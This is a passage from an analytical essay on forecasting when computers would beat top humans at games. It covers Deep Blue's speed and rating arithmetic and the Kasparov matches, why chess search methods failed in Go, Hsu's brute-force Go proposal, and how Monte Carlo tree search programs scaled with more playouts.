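If each tenfold speedup adds 200 rating points, a gain of 300 points requires a speedup of 10^1.5, or about 32. The machine would then have matched Kasparov at 24 million positions a second. Between 1988 and 1991, the speed of the team's machines rose from 720,000 positions a second to 7 million, doubling about every eleven months. At that pace, they would have reached 24 million in late 1992 or early 1993. If each tenfold speedup adds 257 points instead, 11 million positions a second would have been enough, and the machines would have reached that speed around the end of 1991.

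Drawing level would not have made the machine a likely winner. For a lead of 100 points, it would have needed to search 75 million positions a second, a speed it would have reached in about 1994 at the same pace. Hsu's answer in the Edmonton survey was also 1994.

Deep Blue arrived years after its planned date, partly because its hardware was late. According to Hsu's slides for a later talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, work on the new chip was not in full swing until 1992, the year the team had hoped to play its first game, and the first usable version came in 1995. The 1997 machine had 480 chips instead of 1,000, and together they were only 80 to 100 times as fast as one chip, so it ran at a fifth of its planned speed.

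The speed needed to beat Kasparov had also been in doubt. According to notes on a talk by Hsu in the *Computer Chess Club Archives*, he thought it took a "normalized search depth" of 13 plies. Deep Thought reached 10 plies and the Deep Blue prototype 11, according to the same notes. At six times the work per ply, searching three plies deeper than Deep Thought requires 216 times its speed, or about 160 million positions a second. That is between the speeds of the machine that lost in 1996 and the one that won in 1997. But Hsu gave the talk after the 1997 match, when he knew which machine had been good enough.

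At 200 points per ply, three extra plies should have added 600 points, twice the gap to Kasparov. Hsu must have either wanted a large safety margin or no longer expected 200 points from every ply. The thresholds range from 11 million to 160 million positions a second, or about four doublings. If machines double in speed roughly once a year, the date is uncertain by about four years, even though the forecaster knows the current machine's rating, the champion's rating and the trend in speed.

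### The two matches

The first version of Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. According to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, it won the opening game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2 with three wins and two draws in the remaining games. In the 1993 Usenet discussion, one participant had guessed that a computer would win a single game in 1996 and a match in 2020.

The cautious planning rule implied that this machine had a lead of 125 rating points over its opponent and should have scored about four out of six. It scored two. If the lead had been real, a result that bad would occur only a few times in a hundred, so the rule probably overstated the machine's strength, at least against this opponent.

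When Hsu's team described its plans in 1990, Kasparov accepted that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but added, "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players would prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses, and he won the last two games of the 1996 match in much this way.

For the rematch, IBM used a faster machine with a revised chip. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin had also worked full-time since August 1996 on testing the machine and developing its chess knowledge, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. Deep Blue then won the sixth game and the match, 3½–2½. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine was the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament conditions.

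Deep Blue had doubled its speed, from 100 million to 200 million positions a second. Under the planning rule, a doubling adds 60 rating points, enough to raise an expected score of 2 out of 6 to about 2½. The machine scored 3½. The extra point may reflect its better chess knowledge, a worse performance by Kasparov, or luck, and a single match is far too short to distinguish these explanations.

### Was Deep Blue the stronger player?

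Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points over Kasparov. If about half the games end in draws, as they did in 1997, the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of roughly 150 points for Kasparov to one of 325 points for Deep Blue. A machine exactly as strong as Kasparov would win a six-game match 39% of the time, and a machine 100 points weaker would win about one match in ten.

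More games would have helped show which player was stronger, but IBM closed the project. Kasparov writes in *The chess master and the computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that he would have liked his chances in a 1998 rematch if he had prepared better. He scored 6½ points to Deep Blue's 5½ over their two matches, though he faced a different machine in each.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also distinguishes between winning the match and having the higher rating. It dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. Kasparov's record was then 2851. The list covers programs on standard hardware, so the date applies to computers that people could buy. The comparison is rough because the association rates programs by their games against one another, so its scale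 may not match the human one exactly.

Results against people also suggest that the lead was still in dispute around then. Jeff Atwood, the programmer who writes Coding Horror, noted that every match between a world champion and a computer since 1997 had ended in a tie, including two that Kasparov played in 2003. He cited the statistician Jeff Sonas, who found that computers were pulling away from everyone except the top 200 players. Players ranked from about 20th to 200th still scored 35% to 40% against the best programs, as they had a few years earlier, and the top twenty were drawing their matches. Atwood concluded that faster hardware and better algorithms were unlikely to improve the programs meaningfully, but by July 2020 the top rating on the Swedish list had reached 3558.

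The accuracy of the forecasts depends on whether the target was met in 1997 or 2006. If the target was a program on an ordinary computer that outranked every human, 2006 is the right year, so the Edmonton mean of 2005 was one year early and Levy's graph was twelve years early. The survey question was ambiguous, but when other members of the Usenet group asked Hyatt, who had taken part, he said he had understood it to mean winning a match for the championship. By that reading, 1997 is the right year, and the mean was eight years late.

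AI Impacts rates the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, the level of a human beginner. By that estimate, machines took about 49 years to cross the human range, though the rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. A forecast of "human-level" chess could have been correct if it named 1966, when a program first matched the average tournament player, or 1988, when one first beat a leading grandmaster in a tournament.

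### What the money bought

IBM took up the project in 1989, and Deep Blue's custom chips put it far ahead of ordinary computers. In about 2006 Atwood's new home computer searched 4.45 million positions a second, a speed that Hsu's machines had passed by 1991. Atwood's computer would have needed to be 45 times faster, or five and a half doublings, to match Deep Blue's 200 million. If speed doubles every 18 months to two years, a home computer would have reached that speed between about 2014 and 2017.

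A forecaster who correctly guessed the necessary speed, but assumed that nobody would pay for special hardware, could therefore have predicted the win almost twenty years too late. Using many ordinary computers together would have removed much of this delay. Atwood cites an estimate that 24 machines, each with two dual-core processors, could have matched Deep Blue's speed in January 2006.

More money might also have brought the date forward. Hsu notes that at least one computer of the same type as Deep Blue's had more than 4,000 processors, compared with Deep Blue's 30. A buyer who paid for a system that large could have had a chess machine over a hundred times faster with the same chips. Hsu had the chips made in a process that was no longer state of the art, with smallest features of 0.6 microns. He thought that a new design in a 0.35-micron process could search 30 million positions a second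 on each chip, and that a few such chips in a personal computer might beat Kasparov.

Chip technology set only loose limits on the date of Deep Blue's win. A better-funded project might have reached the same speed some years sooner if its design had been ready, and without IBM the wait could have been much longer. A forecaster can't tell from the trend in chip performance which of these will happen.

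Ordinary computers turned out not to need Deep Blue's speed to match Kasparov. In the 1993 Usenet discussion, Richard Title calculated that a 100 MHz Pentium, about four times faster than existing computers, would let a program search less than one ply deeper and so add less than 200 points to its rating. A program rated 2400 would reach 2600 at best, "still not in Kasparov's league". This hardware-driven forecast was sensible for the programs of 1993, but a modern version of Stockfish plays at Kasparov's 1997 level on a computer of that speed.

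### Deep Blue and the rating record

A machine can arrive ahead of schedule because progress suddenly speeds up. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the Swedish association's ratings from 1984 to 2018. It fitted a straight line to past progress and calculated how many years of progress at that rate each new record represented. No record represented ten years or more, and the largest notable jump, in 2008, represented four.

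This steady record doesn't include Deep Blue, because the association tests programs on standard hardware. If Hsu is right that Deep Blue performed at about 2875 in 1997, the machine was roughly nine years ahead of the list, which passed that level in 2006. That would be just short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though Hsu's estimate is weak.

Deep Blue's win was in line with the progress of earlier special-purpose machines. Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought had an official US rating of 2552 by the summer of 1990, a gain of 50 points a year. At that rate, a successor would have gained the remaining 350 points needed to reach Kasparov's level in seven years, by 1997.

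The exact agreement is partly luck. A line from Mac Hack in 1966, the first program to play like an average tournament player (about 1500), to Deep Thought reaches Kasparov's level in 1998. Levy's line from 1967 to 1985 reaches it in 1994. But all three dates fall within three years of the 1997 match. They are closer than the builders' "perhaps as soon as 1992", although the builders knew far more about the machine. Past ratings already included the effects of delays, budgets and diminishing returns from speed, while the builders had to estimate each of these.

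## Why did the chess method fail in Go?

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best Go programs were still weak. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), the astrophysicist Piet Hut estimated that a reasonably intelligent person could beat any of them after a few months of practice. Go programmers had known about the chess method for decades. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, Jon Diamond's program of 1973 was probably the first to use alpha-beta search in Go. The program played at about 20 to 25 kyu, little better than a beginner.

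The chess method is harder to use in Go because each position has far more possible moves, which limits how far ahead a program can look, and because there is no quick way to score the positions it reaches. Faster computers make up for the extra moves at a fairly predictable rate, but they help with scoring only if the program has a sound method for it.

### Too many moves

The first player in Go can choose any of 361 points, and each stone played reduces the choices by about one. The average over a 200-move game is about 260 choices per move, though many writers, including Hsu, use a round 200. At 200 choices per move, Go has 1.6 billion lines of play after four plies, compared with about 1.5 million in chess.

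Alpha-beta pruning shrinks both trees but leaves a wide gap. With 35 moves per position and perfect move ordering, a 12-ply search in chess covers about 4 billion positions, or about 20 seconds' work at Deep Blue's speed. In Go the same depth requires:

200^6 + 200^6 − 1 ≈ 1.3 × 10^14 positions

At the same speed, this would take about a week per move. In 20 seconds, the machine would search only about eight plies deep.

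At 200 rating points per ply, losing four plies would have dropped Deep Blue from about 2875 to 2075, which is still the level of a strong club player, well above a beginner. A ply may be worth more or less in Go, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the number of possible moves was not the whole problem.

### Why counting misleads

A chess program can learn a lot about a position by counting pieces. Hans Berliner told The New York Times that at world champion level, losing a single pawn may decide the game 99% of the time. In Go, all stones have the same value, as Cazenave points out in *Strategic Evaluation in Complex Domains*, and a player can lose a battle in one corner and still win the game.

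The obvious alternative is to count territory. *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) describes the simplest rule, which is to add one for every black stone and every empty point that borders only black stones, and subtract one for every white equivalent. This count is fast, and it is correct once the players have filled nearly the whole board. But people stop after about 250 moves on a full-sized board, because both players can see who will control each area. A program would have to play on to about move 720 before the count became reliable.

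Until then, the count is wrong because it includes doomed stones as if they were safe. A group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes can never be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. If a group can't make two eyes, escape or capture its attackers, it is dead, and its area goes to the opponent.

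In this example, seven black stones (X) at the edge of the board enclose three empty points, and White's stones (O), which are safe, surround the group:

```
. O O O O O O O .
. O X X X X X O .
. O X a b c X O .
-----------------  edge of the board
```

The simple count gives Black ten points, seven for the stones and three for a, b and c. This is right if it is Black's turn, because Black plays at b, which leaves separate eyes at a and c, and the group lives. If it is White's turn, White plays at b instead. Black can capture this stone by playing at both a and c, but that leaves only one eye, at b, so the group is dead and all ten points go to White. The position is worth +10 or −10 to Black depending on who moves next, but the simple count gives +10 in both cases.

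The shape of the space matters too, so counting a group's empty points isn't enough to tell whether it will live. A surrounded group with four empty points in a line lives even if the opponent moves first, but one whose four points form a square dies even if its owner moves first.

A program could store rules for shapes this simple, or search a few plies. Most groups in real games are harder because they are only partly enclosed. Bouzy and Cazenave give the example of a weak black group beside a weak white one, each touching four empty points. Whoever plays first can capture the other's group. A group's death also makes the stones around it safer, which may change the fate of the next group, so the program has to evaluate the board again. Müller concluded in *Playing it Safe* that fixed rules cannot prove in general whether stones are safe, and that a program has to search to find out.

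Go programs therefore ran searches inside their evaluation functions. The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, checked for captures, connections, eyes and the safety of each group before it added up a score. It made only three or four evaluations a second on a 166 MHz Pentium, according to a description in the Nippon Foundation's online library. Its programmer, David Fotland, wrote in *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (1993) that it examined fewer than 100 positions before each move, while a chess program on a PC could examine 100,000.

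### Which obstacle mattered more?

Michael Reiss, who wrote the program Go4++, estimated that a computer would need about 30,000 years to look as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue could in chess in three seconds. Hafner (2002), in *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, reports his estimate along with figures that roughly reproduce it. Deep Blue could search 600 million positions in three seconds, enough for about 11 plies. With 240 moves per position instead of 35, and alpha-beta pruning in both games, the same depth requires about 40,000 times as many positions. An ordinary chess program evaluated 300,000 positions a second and a Go program about two dozen, a difference of 12,500 times. Deep Blue's special hardware made it about 670 times faster than the ordinary chess program. Together:

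3 seconds × 40,000 × 12,500 × 670 ≈ 30,000 years

By this measure, the extra moves account for somewhat more of the gap than the slow evaluation. If speed were the only problem, faster hardware would eventually close the whole gap. That would take about 38 doublings, or more than 75 years if speed doubles every two years. But Hafner adds that Go programs had trouble evaluating positions correctly, and faster hardware alone does not correct a wrong score.

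Smaller boards help to separate the problem of tree size from the problem of evaluating positions. On a 9 by 9 board, a game lasts about 60 moves and offers about 50 choices per turn, not many more than chess. Bouzy and Cazenave cite estimates of 10^85 positions for its game tree and 10^123 for that of chess. If tree size were the main obstacle, programs should have played 9 by 9 Go well, but they were much weaker than people. Bouzy and Cazenave blame the evaluation function and reject the explanation that fewer researchers had worked on the game.

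Unlike Go, go-moku has been solved completely. Players try to get five stones in a row on a 15 by 15 board, and researchers found a winning strategy even though the first player has 225 choices for the opening move. Threats in go-moku are easy to recognise and often force a reply, so a program can ignore most of the legal moves.

Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who developed a Go program at the University of Alberta, also call evaluation the "bigger problem" in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* They note that programs improved dramatically once sampling methods let them skip evaluation. Skipping it may not explain the whole improvement, because those methods also searched promising moves more deeply than others. Together with the results on small boards, though, the improvement makes evaluation the more likely main obstacle.

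The chess method worked in Go where positions were easy to judge and offered few moves. Thomas Wolf's program GoTools used alpha-beta search to solve life-and-death problems at the level of an amateur 5 dan, and it found a mistake in a published collection. But it could handle only completely enclosed groups with 13 or fewer empty points, which are rare in real games.

### Programs built from human knowledge

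Most Go programmers tried to write down what good players know. Albert Zobrist's 1968 program treated each stone as a source of influence that faded with distance, and was just good enough to beat a beginner. Later programs divided the stones into groups and worked out which to attack or defend.

Fotland spent ten years of his spare time on Many Faces. By 1993 it had about 30,000 lines of code for playing the game, 200 rules for suggesting moves, hundreds of patterns and more than 36,000 moves from standard corner openings. It was ranked 13 kyu in the United States. A typical position had about 200 possible moves, but the program considered only five or ten. Handtalk, the leading program of the mid-1990s, considered about four moves and searched very little.

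These programs were limited by what their programmers could explain. Even strong players struggled to say how they chose their moves. Fotland told Hafner that much of his early code was "just plain wrong" because he did not yet understand Go well enough. He had also written programs for chess, checkers and Othello, and finished each in a year or two.

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered more than a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap, and smaller prizes for wins with extra stones. No program won a prize with fewer than 11 stones before the sponsorship ended. The table combines prize games, which Smart Games and computer-go.info record, with other games from the same decade:

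| Year | Program | Opponent | Extra stones | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | Ing challengers | 17 | Won the prize |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | Youth players | 15 | Lost all three games |
| 1995 | Handtalk | Three youth champions aged 9 or 10 | 15, then 13 | Won two of three each time |
| 1997 | Handtalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 | Won two of three |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Martin Müller, amateur 6 dan | 29 | Lost by six points |
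| 1998 | Handtalk | Jean-loup Gailly, amateur 5 kyu | 20 | Lost |

The programs' strength depended heavily on how well the opponent knew them. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts the trainee professionals as amateur 6 dan, so an even result with 11 stones puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu. By the same conversion, Müller's win puts Many Faces below 23 kyu, close to a complete beginner. Yet Many Faces won the Ing tournament against other programs a few months later. According to computer-go.info, Gailly had played many games against Handtalk to find its weaknesses, although he faced the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that won prizes.

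In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001) describes how he overcame the 29-stone handicap. Most of the program's moves were reasonable, but it misjudged which of its groups were safe. It wasted several moves trying to save a group in one corner, then lost another whose two eye spaces looked secure but depended on each other. A simple count would have scored the second group as Black's until very late in the game.

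### Did faster computers help?

Computer speeds kept doubling about every two years, but computer-go.info reports that this had little effect on Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. The British Go Association also says that the best programs' algorithms "did not scale well, if at all". Both are later judgements by people who followed the field, so they are weaker evidence than Ken Thompson's matches between copies of Belle, which directly measured the gain from deeper search.

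The way the programs worked makes these judgements plausible. Go4++ tried about 40 moves, scored the position after each and played the move with the best score. A computer ten times faster would run the same procedure in a tenth of the time and choose the same move.

Using the extra speed to consider more moves could even have made a program worse. Fotland let Many Faces evaluate only reasonable moves, because an error in its evaluation function might otherwise make it play a terrible one. A program that scores 200 moves instead of ten has many more chances to overrate a bad one. Searching deeper would correct some of these errors, but only if the program could evaluate the later positions more reliably.

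Progress in Go therefore seems to have been limited by algorithms in these years. In 2002 Fotland thought a strong program would have to learn from its own mistakes, but said that "no one knows how to do that yet". Reiss had an idea for a program that would learn from professional games, but said working on it would take too much time away from updating Go4++.

### Hsu's case for brute force

Hsu thought Go programmers had given up on brute force too soon and were repeating the mistake of early chess researchers, who had tried for decades to make programs select moves as people do. In October 2007 he argued in IEEE Spectrum that a brute-force machine could play Go at world champion level within ten years. He had moved to Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where he was organising a student project to test the idea.

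His plan relied on pruning to deal with the number of moves. Besides alpha-beta, he proposed null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had not used. The program simulates a pass by one player, which gives the opponent two moves in a row. If a shallower search shows that the player is still doing well, the program stops examining that line. This can cause errors in chess, where passing is illegal and a player may lose only because they have to move. That problem doesn't arise in Go because players may pass.

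A program can also apply null-move pruning again inside the shallower search. Hsu wrote that this, combined with alpha-beta, "appears" to reduce the branching factor to the square root of its square root. For a 12-ply search, his rule gives:

no pruning: 200^12 ≈ 4 × 10^27 positions

alpha-beta: about 200^6 ≈ 6 × 10^13 positions

with repeated null-move pruning: about 200^3 = 8 million positions

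Hsu concluded that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 plies in Go but could not evaluate the resulting positions properly. Deciding whether one group of stones lives may require searching between a thousand and a million positions, and a typical game may have more than ten such groups. Because each group can affect its neighbours, the worst case for ten groups is a search of a million to the tenth power, or 10^60, positions.

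To avoid this, Hsu proposed caching. The program would store the result of each fight, along with the points on the board that the result depended on, and reuse it as long as nothing had changed at those points. Chess programmers had tried a similar method, which made the search tree three or four times smaller, but the bookkeeping slowed the program by the same factor. Hsu expected it to work better in Go because most fights affect only a small part of the board. He thought it "conceivable" that evaluating a whole position would then require searching no more than a thousand to a million positions, about the same as for a single fight.

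Faster hardware would pay for these evaluations. Hsu expected three gains:

- A single new chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
- Combining 480 of these chips would add another factor of 100, since they could not share the work perfectly.
- Ten years of progress in chip technology would add another factor of 100.

These multiply to make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. It could examine a million positions for each evaluation and still evaluate 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did in chess.

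### The untested steps

The hardware estimate was the best supported, because Deep Blue had already shown how much speed a machine loses when 480 chips share the work. The last factor of 100 depends on speed doubling every 18 months for ten years. If speed doubles every two years instead, it grows only 32-fold in that time, and the machine would arrive a little over three years later.

Hsu gave no results from Go for the pruning or the caching. Null-move pruning works only if the program can recognise that a player is still doing well after a pass, so it depends on the reliable evaluation that Go programs lacked. In chess, the gains from caching had only offset its overhead. If fights affected one another more than Hsu hoped, and each evaluation took a billion positions instead of a million, the machine would have to be another thousand times faster, which would take ten doublings in speed,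 or 15 to 20 years.

A Go evaluation function would have needed more than perfect answers about which groups live. Early in a game, when most of the board is open and few groups are in immediate danger, the program also has to judge how much territory a loose framework of stones will eventually yield.

It was also unclear how well a program would play if it searched 12 plies. Chess programmers had measured how much strength each extra ply added, but Hsu had no such measurements for Go. He assumed that the best Go players calculate about as deeply as the best chess players. Fotland had argued that Go players look much further ahead, because a move changes less of the board and the result is easier to picture. Even a beginner can follow a ladder, a forced chase across the board, for 60 moves. A 12-ply search would miss the end of such a chase unless the program followed forced lines separately.

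AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about a year and a half before Hsu's ten-year deadline. His hardware-driven forecast was nearly right about the date, but AlphaGo won with neural networks and sampling, so its win doesn't confirm his calculation of the computing power brute force would need.

Hsu's figures don't lead to a single date either. He had a "gut feeling" that a trillion positions a second would be enough, which was a hundredth of the speed he planned for. His first two gains, each a hundredfold, would already give two trillion, using the generation of chips that was entering production in 2007. If his gut feeling was right, suitable hardware was nearly available when he wrote, and most of the ten years would have gone into making the pruning and caching work.

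## What did Monte Carlo tree search change?

Hsu's brute-force plan, published in October 2007, needed an accurate evaluation of every position. By then, the best Go programs no longer tried to produce one. Instead, they ran many playouts, which are quick games finished with random or nearly random moves, and counted how often each side won. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) combines playouts with a search that devotes most of them to the most promising moves. Programs that used it improved from 6 kyu to 6 dan in about seven years, and they played better on faster computers.

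### Playouts instead of an evaluation function

A playout continues until the board is nearly full, when a simple count of territory is reliable. The surrounded black group with three empty points lives in some playouts and dies in others, so the average lies between +10 and −10. That average describes an unsettled group better than a fixed +10, and the programmer doesn't have to write rules for judging which groups are safe.

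*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) applied this idea in a program called Gobble. The program used only the rules of Go and a ban on filling its own eyes, and it played at about 25 kyu on a 9 by 9 board. After 10,000 random games from the empty board, it estimated that the central point was worth about 5 points and the corners 1 or 2. Human beginners learn the same preference for the center as a rule of thumb.

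Gobble's main practical problem was noise. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving the error takes four times as many games. Brügmann calculated that if results vary by about 100 points, a program needs about 10,000 games to find a move's value to within one point. The 286 PC used to develop Gobble took about a minute to play several hundred games.

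A faster computer would have reduced the noise, but Gobble would still have misjudged moves that work only against a careless opponent. Suppose Black makes a threat and White has 50 possible replies, only one of which answers it. Black wins 90% of playouts after a wrong reply and 20% after the right one. If White replies at random, Black's average is:

(49 × 90% + 1 × 20%) ÷ 50 = 88.6%

A competent opponent will find the right reply, so the move is really worth 20%. Random playouts put it at 88.6%, and running more of them only makes that wrong figure more precise. Brügmann's program Gobble made pointless threats and hopeless invasions, and he suspected that it rated safe stones as half dead because a random player might not answer an attack on them.

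### Four steps, repeated thousands of times

The remedy was to let the replies improve as the search went on. In 2006 Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, described a program, Crazy Stone, that stored the early moves of its playouts in a growing tree. An MCTS program repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

1. It selects a path through the tree from the current position, favouring moves that have done well so far.
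2. It expands the tree by adding a new position at the end of this path.
3. It plays out the rest of the game from there with random or simple moves.
4. It updates the number of visits and wins for every position on the path.

In the example above, the program would soon find that White does much better after one particular reply. It would choose that reply more and more often, so Black's average after the threat would fall from nearly 89% toward 20%. The tree grows deeper where the play looks good for both sides.

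Coulom also tested how to combine the results of different replies. With only 128 playouts on a 9 by 9 board, the plain average undervalued a position by about 3 points. Using the value of the best-looking move, as minimax does, overvalued it by 37 points, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Crazy Stone therefore started close to the average and gave the best move more weight as playouts accumulated.

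#### The UCT rule

A program that always chose the move with the best average might abandon a good move after two unlucky playouts. One that tried all moves equally would waste most of its time. Statisticians study the same dilemma in the form of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, and Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, adapted a solution to game trees in 2006. Their method, UCT, gives each move a score and selects the highest:

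score = average result + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of playouts through the current position, n is the number that continued with this move, and c is a constant that the programmer tunes. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried. With c = 1 and 100 playouts so far, a choice among three moves looks like this:

| Move | Playouts | Wins | Average | Bonus | Score |
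|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program selects C even though it has the worst average, because ten playouts are too few to judge it reliably. If C then loses four times in a row, its score drops to 0.86 and the program switches to B. With c = 0.2, the program would have selected A instead of C.

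When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. The IEEE Spectrum article explains why by comparing a move that has won 7 playouts out of 10 with one that has won 65,000 out of 100,000. The first has the higher average, but the second is a safer choice.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of UCT choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of playouts grows. They did not prove that this happens within a useful time. In their tests on small artificial game trees, the number of playouts needed grew roughly as the branching factor raised to half the depth, much as it does for alpha-beta. For a game of Go with 250 moves per position and 150 plies, that would be about 10^180 playouts. MCTS programs played well with far fewer because random games happen to be a fairly good guide to many Go positions.

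### What MoGo added

MoGo soon made UCT much stronger in Go. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) report that the program entered CGOS, a server for 9 by 9 computer Go, in July 2006 with a rating of 1650. By early August it had reached 1920 and ranked first. General hardware progress can't explain a gain of 270 points in about a month.

One improvement was to make the playouts less random. MoGo looked at the points around the last move, saved stones in danger of immediate capture, and preferred moves that matched small hand-written patterns. But better moves in the playouts did not always make the program stronger. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) reports that it matters much more that both sides play equally well, because if the simulated players defend well but attack badly, weak groups look safe.

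Another improvement revived an idea from Gobble. In ordinary UCT, each playout gives information about only one move from the current position. Rapid action value estimation (RAVE) also applies the playout's result to every point the player occupied later in that playout, which is about half the board. These estimates are cruder but arrive much faster, so the program relies on them early and phases them out as direct results accumulate. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), a survey of these methods, reports that MoGo with RAVE played best with c set to zero. This setting removes the bonus from the UCT rule, even though the proof depends on that bonus.

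### Matches against professionals

MCTS first reached professional level on the 9 by 9 board. MoGo beat Guo Juan, a 5 dan professional, in a fast game in 2007. On 22 August 2009 Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta, became the first program to beat a 9 dan professional in an even game when it defeated Chou Chun-hsun, a former winner of a major international tournament. That win didn't establish that programs were better, and in November 2012 Zen, then the top program, lost six 9 by 9 games in a row to three professionals.

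Coulom had doubted in 2006 that searching the whole board with a single tree would be reasonable on the full 19 by 19 board. Two years later programs were doing just that and winning handicap games against professionals. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, list the main wins, of which these are a selection:

| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Extra stones |
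|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan | 7 |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 5 or 6 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 |

The list leaves out losses, so it makes the programs look stronger than they were. For example, at the event where Fuego beat Chou on the small board, no program could beat Chou on the full board with a seven-stone handicap, although MoGo had done so six months earlier. Sources also disagree about Zen's handicap against Aoba. Even so, programs had improved greatly since the Ing prize games, where they had needed at least 11 stones to beat weaker opponents.

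Ranks on the KGS server are better evidence because they come from many games. The strongest programs before MCTS were ranked 6 kyu there. Zen reached 4 dan by about 2012, which put it in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players, and held a stable 6 dan in November 2013. The rise from 6 kyu to 6 dan is 11 ranks, or at least 1,900 Elo points by the server's conversion. This averages about 270 points a year over the seven years from 2006, compared with 50 a year for chess machines between Belle and Deep Thought.

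Older programs needed Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to stay competitive. Fotland's Many Faces of Go, which contained decades of hand-written knowledge, won the full-board event at the 2008 Computer Olympiad with a new version that used MCTS. MCTS programs won every full-board event at the Olympiad from 2007 to 2013.

### A curve from computing power to strength

Chess forecasters had been able to estimate the value of extra speed since the 1970s, but Go forecasters could not, because a faster computer barely improved the old Go programs. An MCTS program can use any amount of extra time to run more playouts and grow a larger tree, so its programmers could measure how much each doubling of that time improved its play.

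Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, did this by playing MoGo against copies of itself that ran half as many playouts. The table converts their win rates into Elo points:

| Playouts per move | Win rate on 9 by 9 | Elo gain | Win rate on 19 by 19 | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
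| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, doubling a low number of playouts improved the Go program MoGo more than doubling the lowest tested speed improved the chess program Houdini. The gains shrank as the number of playouts grew, as they had in chess. Draws explain part of the decline in chess, but Go games almost never end in a draw under the usual scoring, so something else must have limited MoGo's gains.

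Adding machines also made MoGo stronger. Bourki and colleagues ran a copy on each of 32 computers, and the copies shared their results several times a second. The 32 together beat a single computer in 95% of full-board games, a gain of about 515 points from five doublings. On the small board the gain was only about 200 points, and going from 16 machines to 32 added almost nothing.

These figures come from self-play, which probably exaggerates the gain from more computation, as it does in chess. Coulom had tested Crazy Stone on the small board against GNU Go, which relied on hand-written knowledge. Crazy Stone won 25% of games with four minutes of thinking time, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. The first doubling therefore added about 60 Elo points and the second about 30, though both figures are rough because each match had only 100 games. Bourki and colleagues also cite an experiment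 by Hideki Kato in which an MCTS program's results against GNU Go levelled off as it ran more playouts.

With a curve, a forecaster could now attempt the kind of calculation that Hsu's team had made for Deep Blue. In 2013 the best programs were about four stones weaker than top professionals, or roughly 900 Elo points at the KGS rate. If each doubling of speed added 243 points, as it did for MoGo at 16,000 playouts, closing the gap would take about four doublings, or eight years if speed doubles every two years. At 60 points per doubling, it would take 15 doublings, or 30 years. The 30-year estimate is more realistic because strong programs already ran many playouts, but it may still be too optimistic if gains kept shrinking.

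Programmers may not have had to wait until 2006 for fast enough computers. Brügmann reported that a 1993 workstation could play several hundred small-board games in a few seconds. At that rate it could have played 10,000 in a minute or two, enough to try a modest tree search on the 9 by 9 board, so a small hardware overhang may have existed for small-board Go for years. The full board needs longer playouts and many more of them, so better hardware probably mattered more in the handicap matches. One version of MoGo ran on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer.

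### Where more playouts stopped helping

Zen first beat a 9 dan professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2012. In 2014, an IEEE Spectrum article still gave four stones as the measure of the best programs and noted that progress had slowed. The remaining weakness was in long capturing races, which Go players call semeai. Crazy Stone had lost many of its 2006 games against GNU Go in these races. In a semeai, two groups that can't make two eyes are locked together, and each survives only by capturing the other first.

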